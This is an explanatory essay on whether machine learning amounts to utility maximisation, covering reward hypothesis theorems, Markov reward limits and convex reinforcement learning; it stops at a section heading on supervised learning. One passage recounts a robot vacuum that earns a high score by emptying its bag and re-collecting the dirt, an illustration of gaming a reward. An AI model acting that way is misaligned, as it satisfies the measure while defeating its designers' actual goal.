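# Is all of machine learning utility maximisation?

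## The claim, its terms and three ways to read it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that improve at a task through experience, usually data. A utility function, an idea from economics and decision theory, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A long-standing view in the field is that every kind of machine learning amounts to maximising some utility function.

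Alex Towell put the view about as plainly as anyone has in *Everything is Utility Maximization*, a March 2024 post about a course on artificial intelligence. At its centre stands a list of five lines. Each takes one kind of problem and describes it as utility maximisation:

- Search: the program knows exactly where each move leads and looks for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, such as the cheapest route across a map. For Towell this is utility maximisation without any uncertainty.
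- Planning: moves have uncertain results, but the program knows the odds. A robot's wheels slip one time in ten, say, and the program has to allow for it.
- Reinforcement learning: the program knows neither the odds nor what pays, and has to find out by acting.
- Supervised learning: people supply examples together with the right answers, for instance photographs with labels, and the program has to answer correctly on new examples. Utility here means accurate prediction.
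- Unsupervised learning: the program gets data without answers and has to find structure in them. Utility means reconstructing the data well, or having a model that makes them probable.

In *The AI Course*, another version of the same post, Towell calls this unifying framework the real benefit of the course. But the post does not argue equally for all five lines. Towell discusses search at some length and gives the standard equations for planning and reinforcement learning, but supervised and unsupervised learning get only a line each. These two also differ from the other three because programs that search, plan or learn by reinforcement choose actions that affect what happens next, whereas a program that labels a photograph gives an answer without changing the photograph.

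### The terms, with a forecast of rain

A walker has to decide in the morning whether to carry an umbrella. The day can end with the walker dry and unburdened, dry but lugging an umbrella, or wet. Suppose the walker rates these outcomes at 10, 8 and 0. Those are the utilities. The chance of rain is 30 per cent. Carrying the umbrella brings 8 whatever the weather; leaving it at home brings 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, which averages 7. This average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the act's expected utility. A walker who maximises it takes the umbrella. (The case for averaging in this way rests on axioms about consistent preference.)

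A policy is a rule that gives an act, or a probability for each act, in every situation. With these utilities, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent.

A reward is a number that a learner receives after an act. It measures how good the result was but doesn't show which act would have been best. Suppose a learner carries an umbrella and receives only the number 8. Leaving the umbrella at home might have brought 10 or 0, and the learner can't tell which from the 8.

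A loss measures how bad an output is. Lowering a loss is the same as raising its negative, so a loss can be restated as a utility by putting a minus sign in front of it. The usual loss for forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of mornings that look like this one. With natural logarithms, three possible forecasts fare as follows.

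| Forecast of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Average loss | Excess over the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.795 | 0.184 |
| 15% | 1.897 | 0.163 | 0.683 | 0.072 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. If p is the true distribution and q the forecast, it equals Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The 0.611 in the first row is the lowest average log loss possible for this weather, because no forecast does better on average than the true odds.

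The objective is the quantity that engineers set up a training procedure to raise or lower. Most modern learning programs lower an objective, called the loss, by gradient descent. This method calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the program's adjustable numbers, moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose the forecaster consists of one adjustable number, q, its forecast of rain. The slope of the average log loss at q is 0.7/(1 − q) − 0.3/q. At q = 0.6 the slope is 1.25, so lowering q slightly would reduce the loss. If each step is a tenth of the slope, q moves from 0.6 to 0.475, then to 0.405, then to 0.361, and it eventually settles at 0.3, where the slope is zero. Engineers train large neural networks the same way, but with billions of adjustable numbers, and they estimate the slopes from samples of data because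 they don't know the true frequencies.

### Older and stronger versions

Towell's course taught a standard picture. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), a widely used textbook, organises the whole subject around the rational agent. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The performance measure rates the sequence of states that the surroundings go through. Russell and Norvig call this pattern the standard model and also find it in fields far outside artificial intelligence. Control engineers minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility.

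For them, the notion of an agent is a tool for analysis, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

The boldest general statement comes from Marcus Hutter, a theorist who set out to define the most intelligent possible agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that every task that takes intelligence to solve "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility". In each cycle of this formulation, the agent's policy produces an action from the history so far, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Utility is the sum of future rewards, the value of a policy is the expectation of that sum, and the best agent is the policy with the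 highest value. Hutter supports the claim that this covers every such task by recasting several classes of problems in this form, including sequence prediction and supervised learning.

Hutter does not always say "all". In the introduction to the same article, he limits the claim to most, if not all, known facets of intelligence. *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (Hutter, 2016) also uses the weaker wording, and lists recognising faces among the things that reinforcement learning covers.

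*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, makes a claim that sounds similar but is of a different kind. It proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be seen as serving one goal, getting as much reward as possible from an agent's environment. Its example is a squirrel whose one goal is to keep hunger down. To do that in a real wood, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again, and some social cunning to keep other squirrels from stealing them. None of these abilities needs its own reward. The paper suggests that even a trivial reward, such as one point for each round pebble collected, might also produce a wide range of abilities, since a really good pebble collector would have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

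Silver and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker claim, which they accept, that a suitably chosen reward can in principle encode any behaviour. Object recognition, for example, can be encoded by rewarding each correctly named object. That is roughly what Hutter's "can be formulated" means for supervised learning. Their own claim is "much stronger", that the abilities emerge without being specifically rewarded. They also distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the four co-authors, which holds that all goals come down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for that older hypothesis to hold, rather than affirming or refuting it outright.

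*Reward is enough* gives little support to the last two items on Towell's list of five kinds of utility maximisation. Silver and colleagues, the best-known advocates of reward maximisation, argue that unsupervised learning and prediction may be good principles for understanding experience but do not provide a principle for choosing actions. They say supervised learning from human data can mimic what people already do but has trouble going beyond it. They also find optimisation in general insufficient, because it can maximise any signal and does not specify how an agent and its environment interact. They would therefore reject two of Towell's five kinds as explanations of what makes a system intelligent, while agreeing that each has something to optimise.

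### Problems, procedures and trained systems

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what "is" means in "learning is utility maximisation", because it can mean at least three things.

The claim about problems is that one can write every learning problem as maximising an expected quantity. The claim about procedures is that every learning algorithm works by increasing such a quantity. The claim about trained systems is that a trained system chooses its outputs for their effects.

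Hutter's sentence expresses the claim about problems, because his ideal agent, AIXI, is incomputable. No machine can run it, so its definition doesn't describe any learning procedure that people use. Silver and colleagues also start from the problem, then separately conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error will solve it. They compare the problem to a mountain peak and the means of solving it to the ropes and pitons used in the climb.

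Towell shifts from one claim to another. The list describes kinds of problem, but a few lines later Towell considers what follows "if AI systems maximize utility". Nothing in the list supports Towell's later claim that attention patterns, a part of the internal workings of language models, show "utility gradients".

An image classifier shows how much the claims can differ. Silver and colleagues mention in passing the task of telling crocodiles from logs. Suppose engineers collect ten thousand labelled photographs, build a neural network that assigns each photograph a probability of "crocodile", and train it by gradient descent on log loss.

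The claim about problems holds exactly in this example. If the utility of an answer is minus its log loss, the best classifier is the one with the highest expected utility over the photographs it will be given. The claim about procedures holds approximately. Gradient descent adjusts the network in the direction that lowers the loss on the training photographs. Each step is meant to lower the loss, though it may overshoot.

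After training, the engineers freeze the network's numbers. Given a new photograph, the network multiplies and adds to produce 0.97. This calculation does not use the loss. The network does not compare the consequences of possible answers, and it has no representation of the swimmer who is about to read the result. If the engineers now changed the scoring to reward wrong answers, the same photograph would still produce 0.97. The earlier adjustments that lowered the loss fully explain this output, without reference to the answer's effects.

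The claim about trained systems is still true of some of them. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, trained on a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move it looks ahead through possible continuations and prefers moves that lead to better estimated results, so within the game it does choose its outputs for what they bring about. Because the claim can be true of one network and false of another when both were trained by gradient descent, one has to examine each system to find out whether it holds.

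Each claim needs different evidence. Supporting the claim about problems means writing down a quantity and proving that whatever maximises it also solves the original problem. A learning problem with no such quantity would be a counterexample. Testing the claim about procedures means checking whether the update rule follows the slope of a single function. A rule that learned something useful without following the slope of any function would count against this claim, even if the problem itself could be stated as maximisation.

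For trained systems, the evidence is experimental. Researchers can give a system good reason to believe that a different output would now lead to a better result, then see whether its output changes. They can also look inside the system for a calculation that compares consequences. Observing ordinary behaviour is not enough, because for any behaviour, even a calculator's, someone can construct a utility function that it maximises.

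### Whose utility

Towell ends by saying that the question is "whose utility, and at what cost". The answer to "whose utility" differs among the three claims.

When the claim is about problems, the utility is the designer's, or that of the people the designer works for. Machines "do not have desires and preferences of their own", as Russell and Norvig put it, and the performance measure is at first in the mind of whoever designs or uses the machine. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critique of the field's habits, states the reward hypothesis in these terms, with a designer who conceives of the goal and a learning agent that maximises the reward. The hypothesis is about how well the designer's goal is preserved when it is translated into a reward signal for the agent.

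For procedures, "utility" means the objective, which is often a stand-in for what the designer wants. The rain forecasts show how the two can disagree. The true chance of rain is 30 per cent, and log loss ranks the forecast of 15 per cent above the forecast of 60 per cent, with an excess loss of 0.072 against 0.184. The walker would rank them the other way round. Given the 60 per cent forecast, the walker takes an umbrella, which is the right decision. The 15 per cent forecast is below the walker's threshold of 20 per cent, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home and expected utility drops from 8 to 7. Log loss is therefore not this walker's utility function, though it may still be a sensible objective for a forecaster who serves many walkers with different thresholds.

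Russell and Norvig give a cruder example, a robot vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. Its designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot can get an excellent score by emptying its bag on the floor and picking the dirt up again.

If the claim is about trained systems, the utility function must be the system's own, and the system may not have one. The textbook divides a learning agent into a learning element, which makes improvements, and a performance element, which selects actions. Some performance elements contain a utility function. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the textbook chapter, describes this function as an internalised version of the performance measure, and adds that the two must agree for the agent to count as rational by the external measure. Other designs leave the measure entirely implicit, and Russell and Norvig say that the agent may then do the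 right thing without knowing why.

The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a hypothetical machine of this implicit sort, which a government department might have programmed to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. In the essay's account, the department had a goal, while the robot has code that runs when its camera picks up blue. The essay therefore calls it a confusion of levels to say that the robot wants less blue in the world, as people watching it are tempted to do. Towell's advice for making AI safe, to specify the right utility function, is meant for the department, and whether the robot ends up with a utility function at all depends on what the department built.

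## Search, planning and reinforcement learning

The claim that learning is utility maximisation fits best where a program's actions have consequences that someone can score. This is true of search, planning and reinforcement learning, the first three items on Towell's list.

### The cost of a route and the cost of finding it

A van has to get from junction S to junction G in a town with two other junctions, A and B. All the roads are one-way. S to A takes 1 minute, S to B takes 4, A to B takes 2, A to G takes 6 and B to G takes 2. The van has three possible routes. S–A–G takes 7 minutes, S–B–G takes 6 and S–A–B–G takes 5.

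A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for such problems. It needs a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the time left from each junction, such as the straight-line distance divided by the van's top speed. Suppose the heuristic gives 3 minutes from A, 2 from B and 0 from G. A* adds the minutes already spent on each route it has started to the estimate of the minutes left. It always extends the route with the lowest total next.

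1. From S, the van can be at A after 1 minute (total 1 + 3 = 4) or at B after 4 minutes (total 4 + 2 = 6). A* continues from A.
2. From A, the van can be at B after 3 minutes (total 3 + 2 = 5), which beats the direct road to B, or at G after 7 (total 7). A* continues from B.
3. From B, the van can be at G after 5 minutes (total 5). No other route has a total as low as 5, so A* returns S–A–B–G.

This stopping rule is safe because the heuristic never overestimates, so the total for an unfinished route is never more than the time the route will really take. None of the other routes can therefore be quicker than 5 minutes. If the heuristic wrongly put B at 5 minutes from G, the route through A to B would have a total of 8, and A* would stop at S–A–G, which takes 7 minutes.

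Finding the fastest route translates exactly into utility maximisation. A route's utility is minus its duration, so the fastest route has the highest utility. The problem involves no probabilities.

Towell's *Everything is Utility Maximization* also says that depth-first search minimises memory, breadth-first search guarantees shortest paths and A* minimises total cost, and calls all three "optimization strategies for different utility functions". But memory use is a property of the search, not of the route it finds. Depth-first search follows one route until it gets stuck, then backs up, so it needs to store only that route and the turnings it has not tried. Breadth-first search checks every junction one road away, then every junction two roads away, and so on. If every junction has two exits and the goal is twenty roads away, breadth-first search may have to hold about a million junctions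 in memory, and depth-first search about forty.

In the van's town, a depth-first search that happens to try B first returns S–B–G, which takes 6 minutes. A breadth-first search may return S–A–G, which takes 7 minutes, because it treats the path with the fewest roads as the shortest. Neither program compares routes by duration. Depth-first search uses little memory because of how it works, not because it compares options by memory use. The engineer who weighs memory, computing time and route quality to pick an algorithm might be maximising something, but that is a different decision from the van's, with a different utility function from the van's, which depends only on minutes.

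### When any solution will do

Many searches do not rank their possible solutions. Someone who solves a sudoku, for example, wants a grid that obeys the rules, and no valid grid is better than another. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals in classical planning are typically predicates, or yes-or-no conditions on states of affairs.

One can still write this as maximisation by giving every valid grid a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Usually this does no harm, but it changes the problem in two ways. First, if a puzzle has no solution, every grid scores 0 and is therefore a maximum, but the user wanted to be told that no solution exists. Second, when outcomes depend on chance, the expected utility is the probability of success, so a maximiser has to prefer a plan that works 90 per cent of the time to one that works 80 per cent, a preference the original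 condition didn't include. That preference is often sensible, but someone who wants a plan that works whatever happens, and who counts both of these as failures, is not mistaken about the goal.

### A robot that may slip

When actions have uncertain results, researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. "Markov" means the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

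Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach its charging dock. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Taking the ramp gives a reward of −1 and leads to the dock nine times in ten; otherwise, the wheels slip and the robot lands in a ditch. Taking the corridor gives a reward of −2 and always leads to the dock. From the ditch, the robot can only climb back into the hall, for a reward of −3. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor, γ = 0.9.

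The value V of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, provided the robot acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the reward for act a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the chance that s′ comes next. A planner can start with guesses for V and use the right-hand side to improve them. Suppose it guesses 5 for the hall and 0 for the ditch. One update for the hall compares the two acts:

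- Ramp: −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 7.1
- Corridor: −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.0

The value of the hall rises from 5 to 7.1, and the ramp is narrowly the better act. Next, the ditch gets −3 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 3.39. Since slipping now looks less bad, the ramp's value rises to 7.41. After more rounds the values settle at 7.43 for the hall and 3.69 for the ditch, where the two sides of the equation are equal.

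This translation is exact too. The outcome is the whole run, its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

In reinforcement learning the robot faces the same MDP without knowing the odds or the rewards. Q-learning, the method that Towell describes, keeps an estimate for each act in each state and corrects it after every try. If the estimate for the ramp is 5 and the robot takes the ramp, receives a reward of −1 and reaches the dock, this try gives a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 5.3. The problem is still to maximise expected utility, although whether a learning rule of this kind optimises any single objective is a separate question. The discounted sum of rewards is fixed as the objective from the start, and the robot learns the odds and the rewards, although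 Towell calls this "learning how to learn what to maximize".

### Four axioms and what they deliver

All of this takes the rewards as given. A designer starts from a goal and has to find rewards that express it, which is always possible according to the reward hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires a description of goals that doesn't already contain numbers, usually a set of preferences.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Their preferences are between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. There are four axioms:

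- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, in which case the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 and below 1. Adding the same alternative to both sides doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

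Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as high an expected utility as B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to construct it in a small example. They assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble with some probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst, and its utility is p.

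The walker's ratings can come about in this way. On a scale from 0 (wet) to 10 (dry and unburdened), rating carrying an umbrella at 8 means that the walker finds it as good as an 80 per cent chance of staying dry and unburdened and a 20 per cent chance of getting wet, so the walker takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. The 8 has no meaning apart from such choices. Abel and Ho make the same point about rewards, where a "7" means something only through the preferences it stands for.

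### From utility to reward

For an agent that acts over time, the outcome is a history, the whole sequence of what it observed and did. The four axioms, applied to lotteries over histories, give one number for each complete history. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each step, and the standard theory requires this number to be a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms alone do yield a reward of sorts. Let u be the utility function and let h·t be the history h followed by the step t. Define the reward for t after h as

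r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If each reward is defined as the change in utility that the step brings about, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, and the reward hypothesis is trivially true. But computing the reward requires a record of everything that has happened so far, and may be impossible.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an example in which this dependence on the past cannot be avoided. An agent passes through one of two states, reaches the same third state either way, and then chooses between two more. A diner who eats fish or beef and then orders wine is in the same position if they want white after fish and red after beef. The diner's preferences satisfy all four axioms, but no fixed pair of numbers for "white" and "red" can represent them, because white would need the higher number after fish and the lower one after beef.

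Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t put in front of each of its histories. The axiom requires that, for every step t and all lotteries A and B, the following two mixtures are equally good:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

When γ(t) = 1, the axiom covers a case where a fair coin decides between two histories and a fixed delay must go in front of one of them. It requires indifference about which history gets the delay, even if one is much better than the other. In general, putting t in front of any A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t).

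The reward follows in a few lines. Two equally good mixtures have equal expected utility, so after multiplying by 1 + γ(t),

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

and therefore

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

The quantity on each side is the same for every lottery, so it can depend only on t. Call it r(t). For any history h, then,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the reward for this step added to the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and a computer has checked a version of the proof in the Lean language. The diner's preferences violate the fifth axiom. The diner prefers white wine to red with fish but red to white with beef, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can make a positive difference negative.

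The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step. Requiring a single constant γ, like the robot's 0.9, restricts preferences further. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same kind of recursion from expected utility and an axiom of dynamic consistency, roughly that a plan which is best in advance stays best when the time comes. It also notes that these axioms are sufficient only for agents whose later choices are not random, and adds an assumption to cover the others.

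### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Before Bowling's theorem, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. It proved that, for each of these three kinds, some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example, in a grid world, is "always move in the same direction". Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

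In their most instructive example, an agent has to choose each of two acts in exactly one of two states. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and in each room either rings a bell or stays silent. It has to ring in exactly one room, and either will do. Let x₁ be the total discounted reward it collects in room 1 if it rings there and x₀ the total if it stays silent, and let y₁ and y₀ be the same totals for room 2.

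| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in room 1 only | yes | x₁ + y₀ |
| Ring in room 2 only | yes | x₀ + y₁ |
| Ring in both | no | x₁ + y₁ |
| Ring in neither | no | x₀ + y₀ |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to x₀ + x₁ + y₀ + y₁, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then be larger than the second.

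Such cases are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had a suitable reward. They also devised an efficient algorithm that, given a task and an environment, constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

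In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues attribute the two-state example to a violation of the fifth axiom, because the value of an action in one state depends on behaviour in the other. Giving the robot a little memory fixes this. If its state also records whether it rang in the last room, a reward of 1 each time it does the opposite produces the right behaviour.

How much these results count against the reward hypothesis depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that if a task is a single policy that picks one action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy the best. The reward can be 1 for each action the policy would choose and 0 for any other. They consider this standard too weak because the learner will probably never find the best policy in a complex environment, so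 the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate show that, by that stricter standard, Markov rewards cannot always express aversion to risk. Someone may prefer a reliable 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0, although the coin toss averages 5.5. Economists describe such people with a utility that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. The square root of 5 is 2.24, while the expected square root of the coin toss is 1.66. These preferences maximise expected utility, so they satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories alike, their totals differ only in zero point and unit. So no Markov reward has totals that are the square roots or logarithms of another's.

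The reason is again that the best choice depends on the past. An agent with nothing so far should take the reliable 5. If it has already collected 100, the reliable 5 brings it to 105, with a square root of 10.25, whereas the coin toss has an expected square root of 10.27, so the gamble is now better even though the state and the options are the same. Towell describes rewards as "immediate utility", but that equation fails here because the agent maximises an expected utility but not the expected sum of any Markov reward. The theorem covers all conceivable histories, and Skalse and Abate concede that a suitable reward exists in some environments, for example where the states branch like a tree and the agent gets no further reward after reaching the end of a branch.

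*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* attributes the conflict with risk-sensitive goals to the independence axiom, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes it to the fifth axiom. David Abel co-wrote both papers. Which axiom fails depends on the goal. The square root of the total violates only the fifth, but the example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which penalises variance, violates independence as well. Suppose the score is the mean minus four times the variance. A guaranteed 1 then beats a guaranteed 0. Now mix each of them half and half with another guaranteed 0. The mixture with the 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, while the other mixture still scores 0. The order has reversed, which violates independence.

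Memory helps with risk as well. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a "stock" to the state, a running total of past rewards rescaled for discounting. The agent can then choose differently depending on whether it has 0 or 100. Policies that depend only on the present state and stock are again good enough for many goals, such as doing well in the worst cases or keeping a quantity near a target. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could obtain various specific scores on request. For other goals, researchers use reward machines, which keep track of just enough of what has happened to turn a reward that depends on history into a Markov one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains this idea and extends it to noisy rewards.

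Whether the fifth axiom is needed depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state can include the whole history, every reward is Markov and the four axioms are enough. The fifth axiom adds a constraint only when the designer chooses a smaller state.

Memory helps less with goals about what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But the designer has to know which states those are, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped. No single reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

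### Goals that one number cannot rank

Designers often care about several things at once, and the obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate proved that if a goal combining several rewards is equivalent to a single Markov reward, it is also equivalent to some weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out a single Markov reward for some goals, such as a delivery service's aim of making its worst-served district do as well as possible. If one policy yields a reward of 10 in the north and 0 in the south, another does the opposite, and a third yields 5 in each, the third is best by this standard. But any weighted sum scores it as the average of the other two, so the third can never beat both.

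Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose a courier firm wants as much income as possible, provided that expected fines stay at 10 or below. Plan A brings an income of 50 with fines of 10, and plan B brings 100 with fines of 12. The firm prefers A, since B breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm will toss a coin and, on heads, stay at home with no income and no fines. Plan A then averages 25 with fines of 5, and plan B averages 50 with fines of 6. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

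Some goals violate continuity instead. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any improvement elsewhere. Continuity would require some mixture of this catastrophe and a good safe outcome to be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, but no such mixture exists. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still give expected utilities without continuity, but each is a list of numbers compared in order, like words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions over time. With one catastrophic outcome, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else. Their agent gives up a high reward for a safer path, and pursues reward only where its options are equally safe. It maximises something, but it doesn't have a utility function in the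 usual sense of one number for each outcome.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may not be comparable at all, such as happiness and justice, and asks what common scale could measure a walk on the beach against eating breakfast. A reward function cannot represent the difference between two options being incomparable and being equally good. The paper recommends continuing to use rewards while recognising what is lost by expressing a goal as a reward, and staying open to other ways of expressing goals.

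The reward hypothesis is the third of the paper's dogmas. The first is the habit of modelling environments in detail and agents hardly at all. The second is the view of learning as a search for a solution, after which learning stops. The paper proposes treating learning as endless adaptation instead. This matters for maximisation because an agent can keep increasing its reward without ever reaching a maximum. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) goes further. It accepts that Bowling's theorem settles the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the kind the hypothesis was meant to describe.

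### Goals about the pattern of behaviour

With an ordinary reward, the expected total is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy leads to it. This total is linear in those frequencies, but some useful goals are not.

One such goal is maximum entropy exploration, the subject of *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018). Before a robot has any task, its designers may want it to see as much of its surroundings as possible, so they ask it to spread its visits evenly. Entropy measures this spread and equals −Σ d(x) ln d(x), where d(x) is the share of visits that go to place x. If the robot makes repeated trips from a hall with two doors and always uses the same door, the entropy is 0. A split of 70 to 30 gives 0.611, and an even split gives the maximum, 0.693.

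No fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy. If the left door gives more reward, the best policy always goes left, and if both doors give the same reward, every policy is equally good, even one that never goes right. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) give the general argument in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Every fixed reward has some best policy that never randomises, but when the goal is to maximise entropy, there are environments where every best policy has to randomise.

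Zahavy and colleagues show that a changing reward can work where no fixed reward does, provided the goal is concave, which means that a blend of two patterns of behaviour never scores lower than the same blend of their scores. (The "convex" in their title refers to the same goals restated as costs.) They set up a game between two players, one of which sets the rewards while the other is any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, the reward for each act is the rate at which the overall score would improve if that act became slightly more frequent. When the goal is entropy, this reward is, apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the act's share of visits so far. If the robot has gone left 60 per cent of the time, the reward is 0.511 for the left door and 0.916 for the right, so the algorithm sends it right. The rewards then shift, and the average behaviour over all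 the rounds approaches the even split.

The robot thus maximises a reward in every round, but no single reward across all the rounds. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call each round's reward a pseudo-reward because it depends on the policy it is supposed to judge. They also show that concave goals need not be much harder to learn than ordinary rewards. In large environments with a suitable linear structure, the number of trial runs their method needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. The number grows at the same rate for ordinary rewards, though their guarantee for concave goals leaves an additional error that depends on the class of policies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the step-by-step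 method behind the Bellman equation no longer applies to nonlinear goals, and that ways to solve such problems with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, remain largely unexplored.

It is also unclear whether such a goal is an expected utility. Suppose that each run consists of two trips from the hall. One robot tosses a coin before the run and uses the same door for both trips. Over many runs, its visits split evenly between the doors, so the entropy of its average pattern is the full 0.693. But it uses only one door in any single run, so the entropy of each run is 0. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip uses both doors in half of its runs, which gives an average entropy of 0.347 per run. A robot that remembers the first door and then takes the other gets 0.693 in every run.

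Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out this gap in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. With an ordinary reward, the average of the scores from single runs equals the score of the average pattern of behaviour across runs. With entropy the two differ, and most work on the subject has optimised the score of the average pattern, even for robots that will get only one run in the real world. That score isn't the expectation of any number assigned to single histories, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover it when the outcomes are histories. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which goals about the average pattern are good at ranking policies but cannot fully rank individual histories. The average of the single-run scores is an expected utility, and Mutti and colleagues convert maximising it into an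 ordinary MDP whose states record the history so far.

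## Supervised learning as a decision with one step

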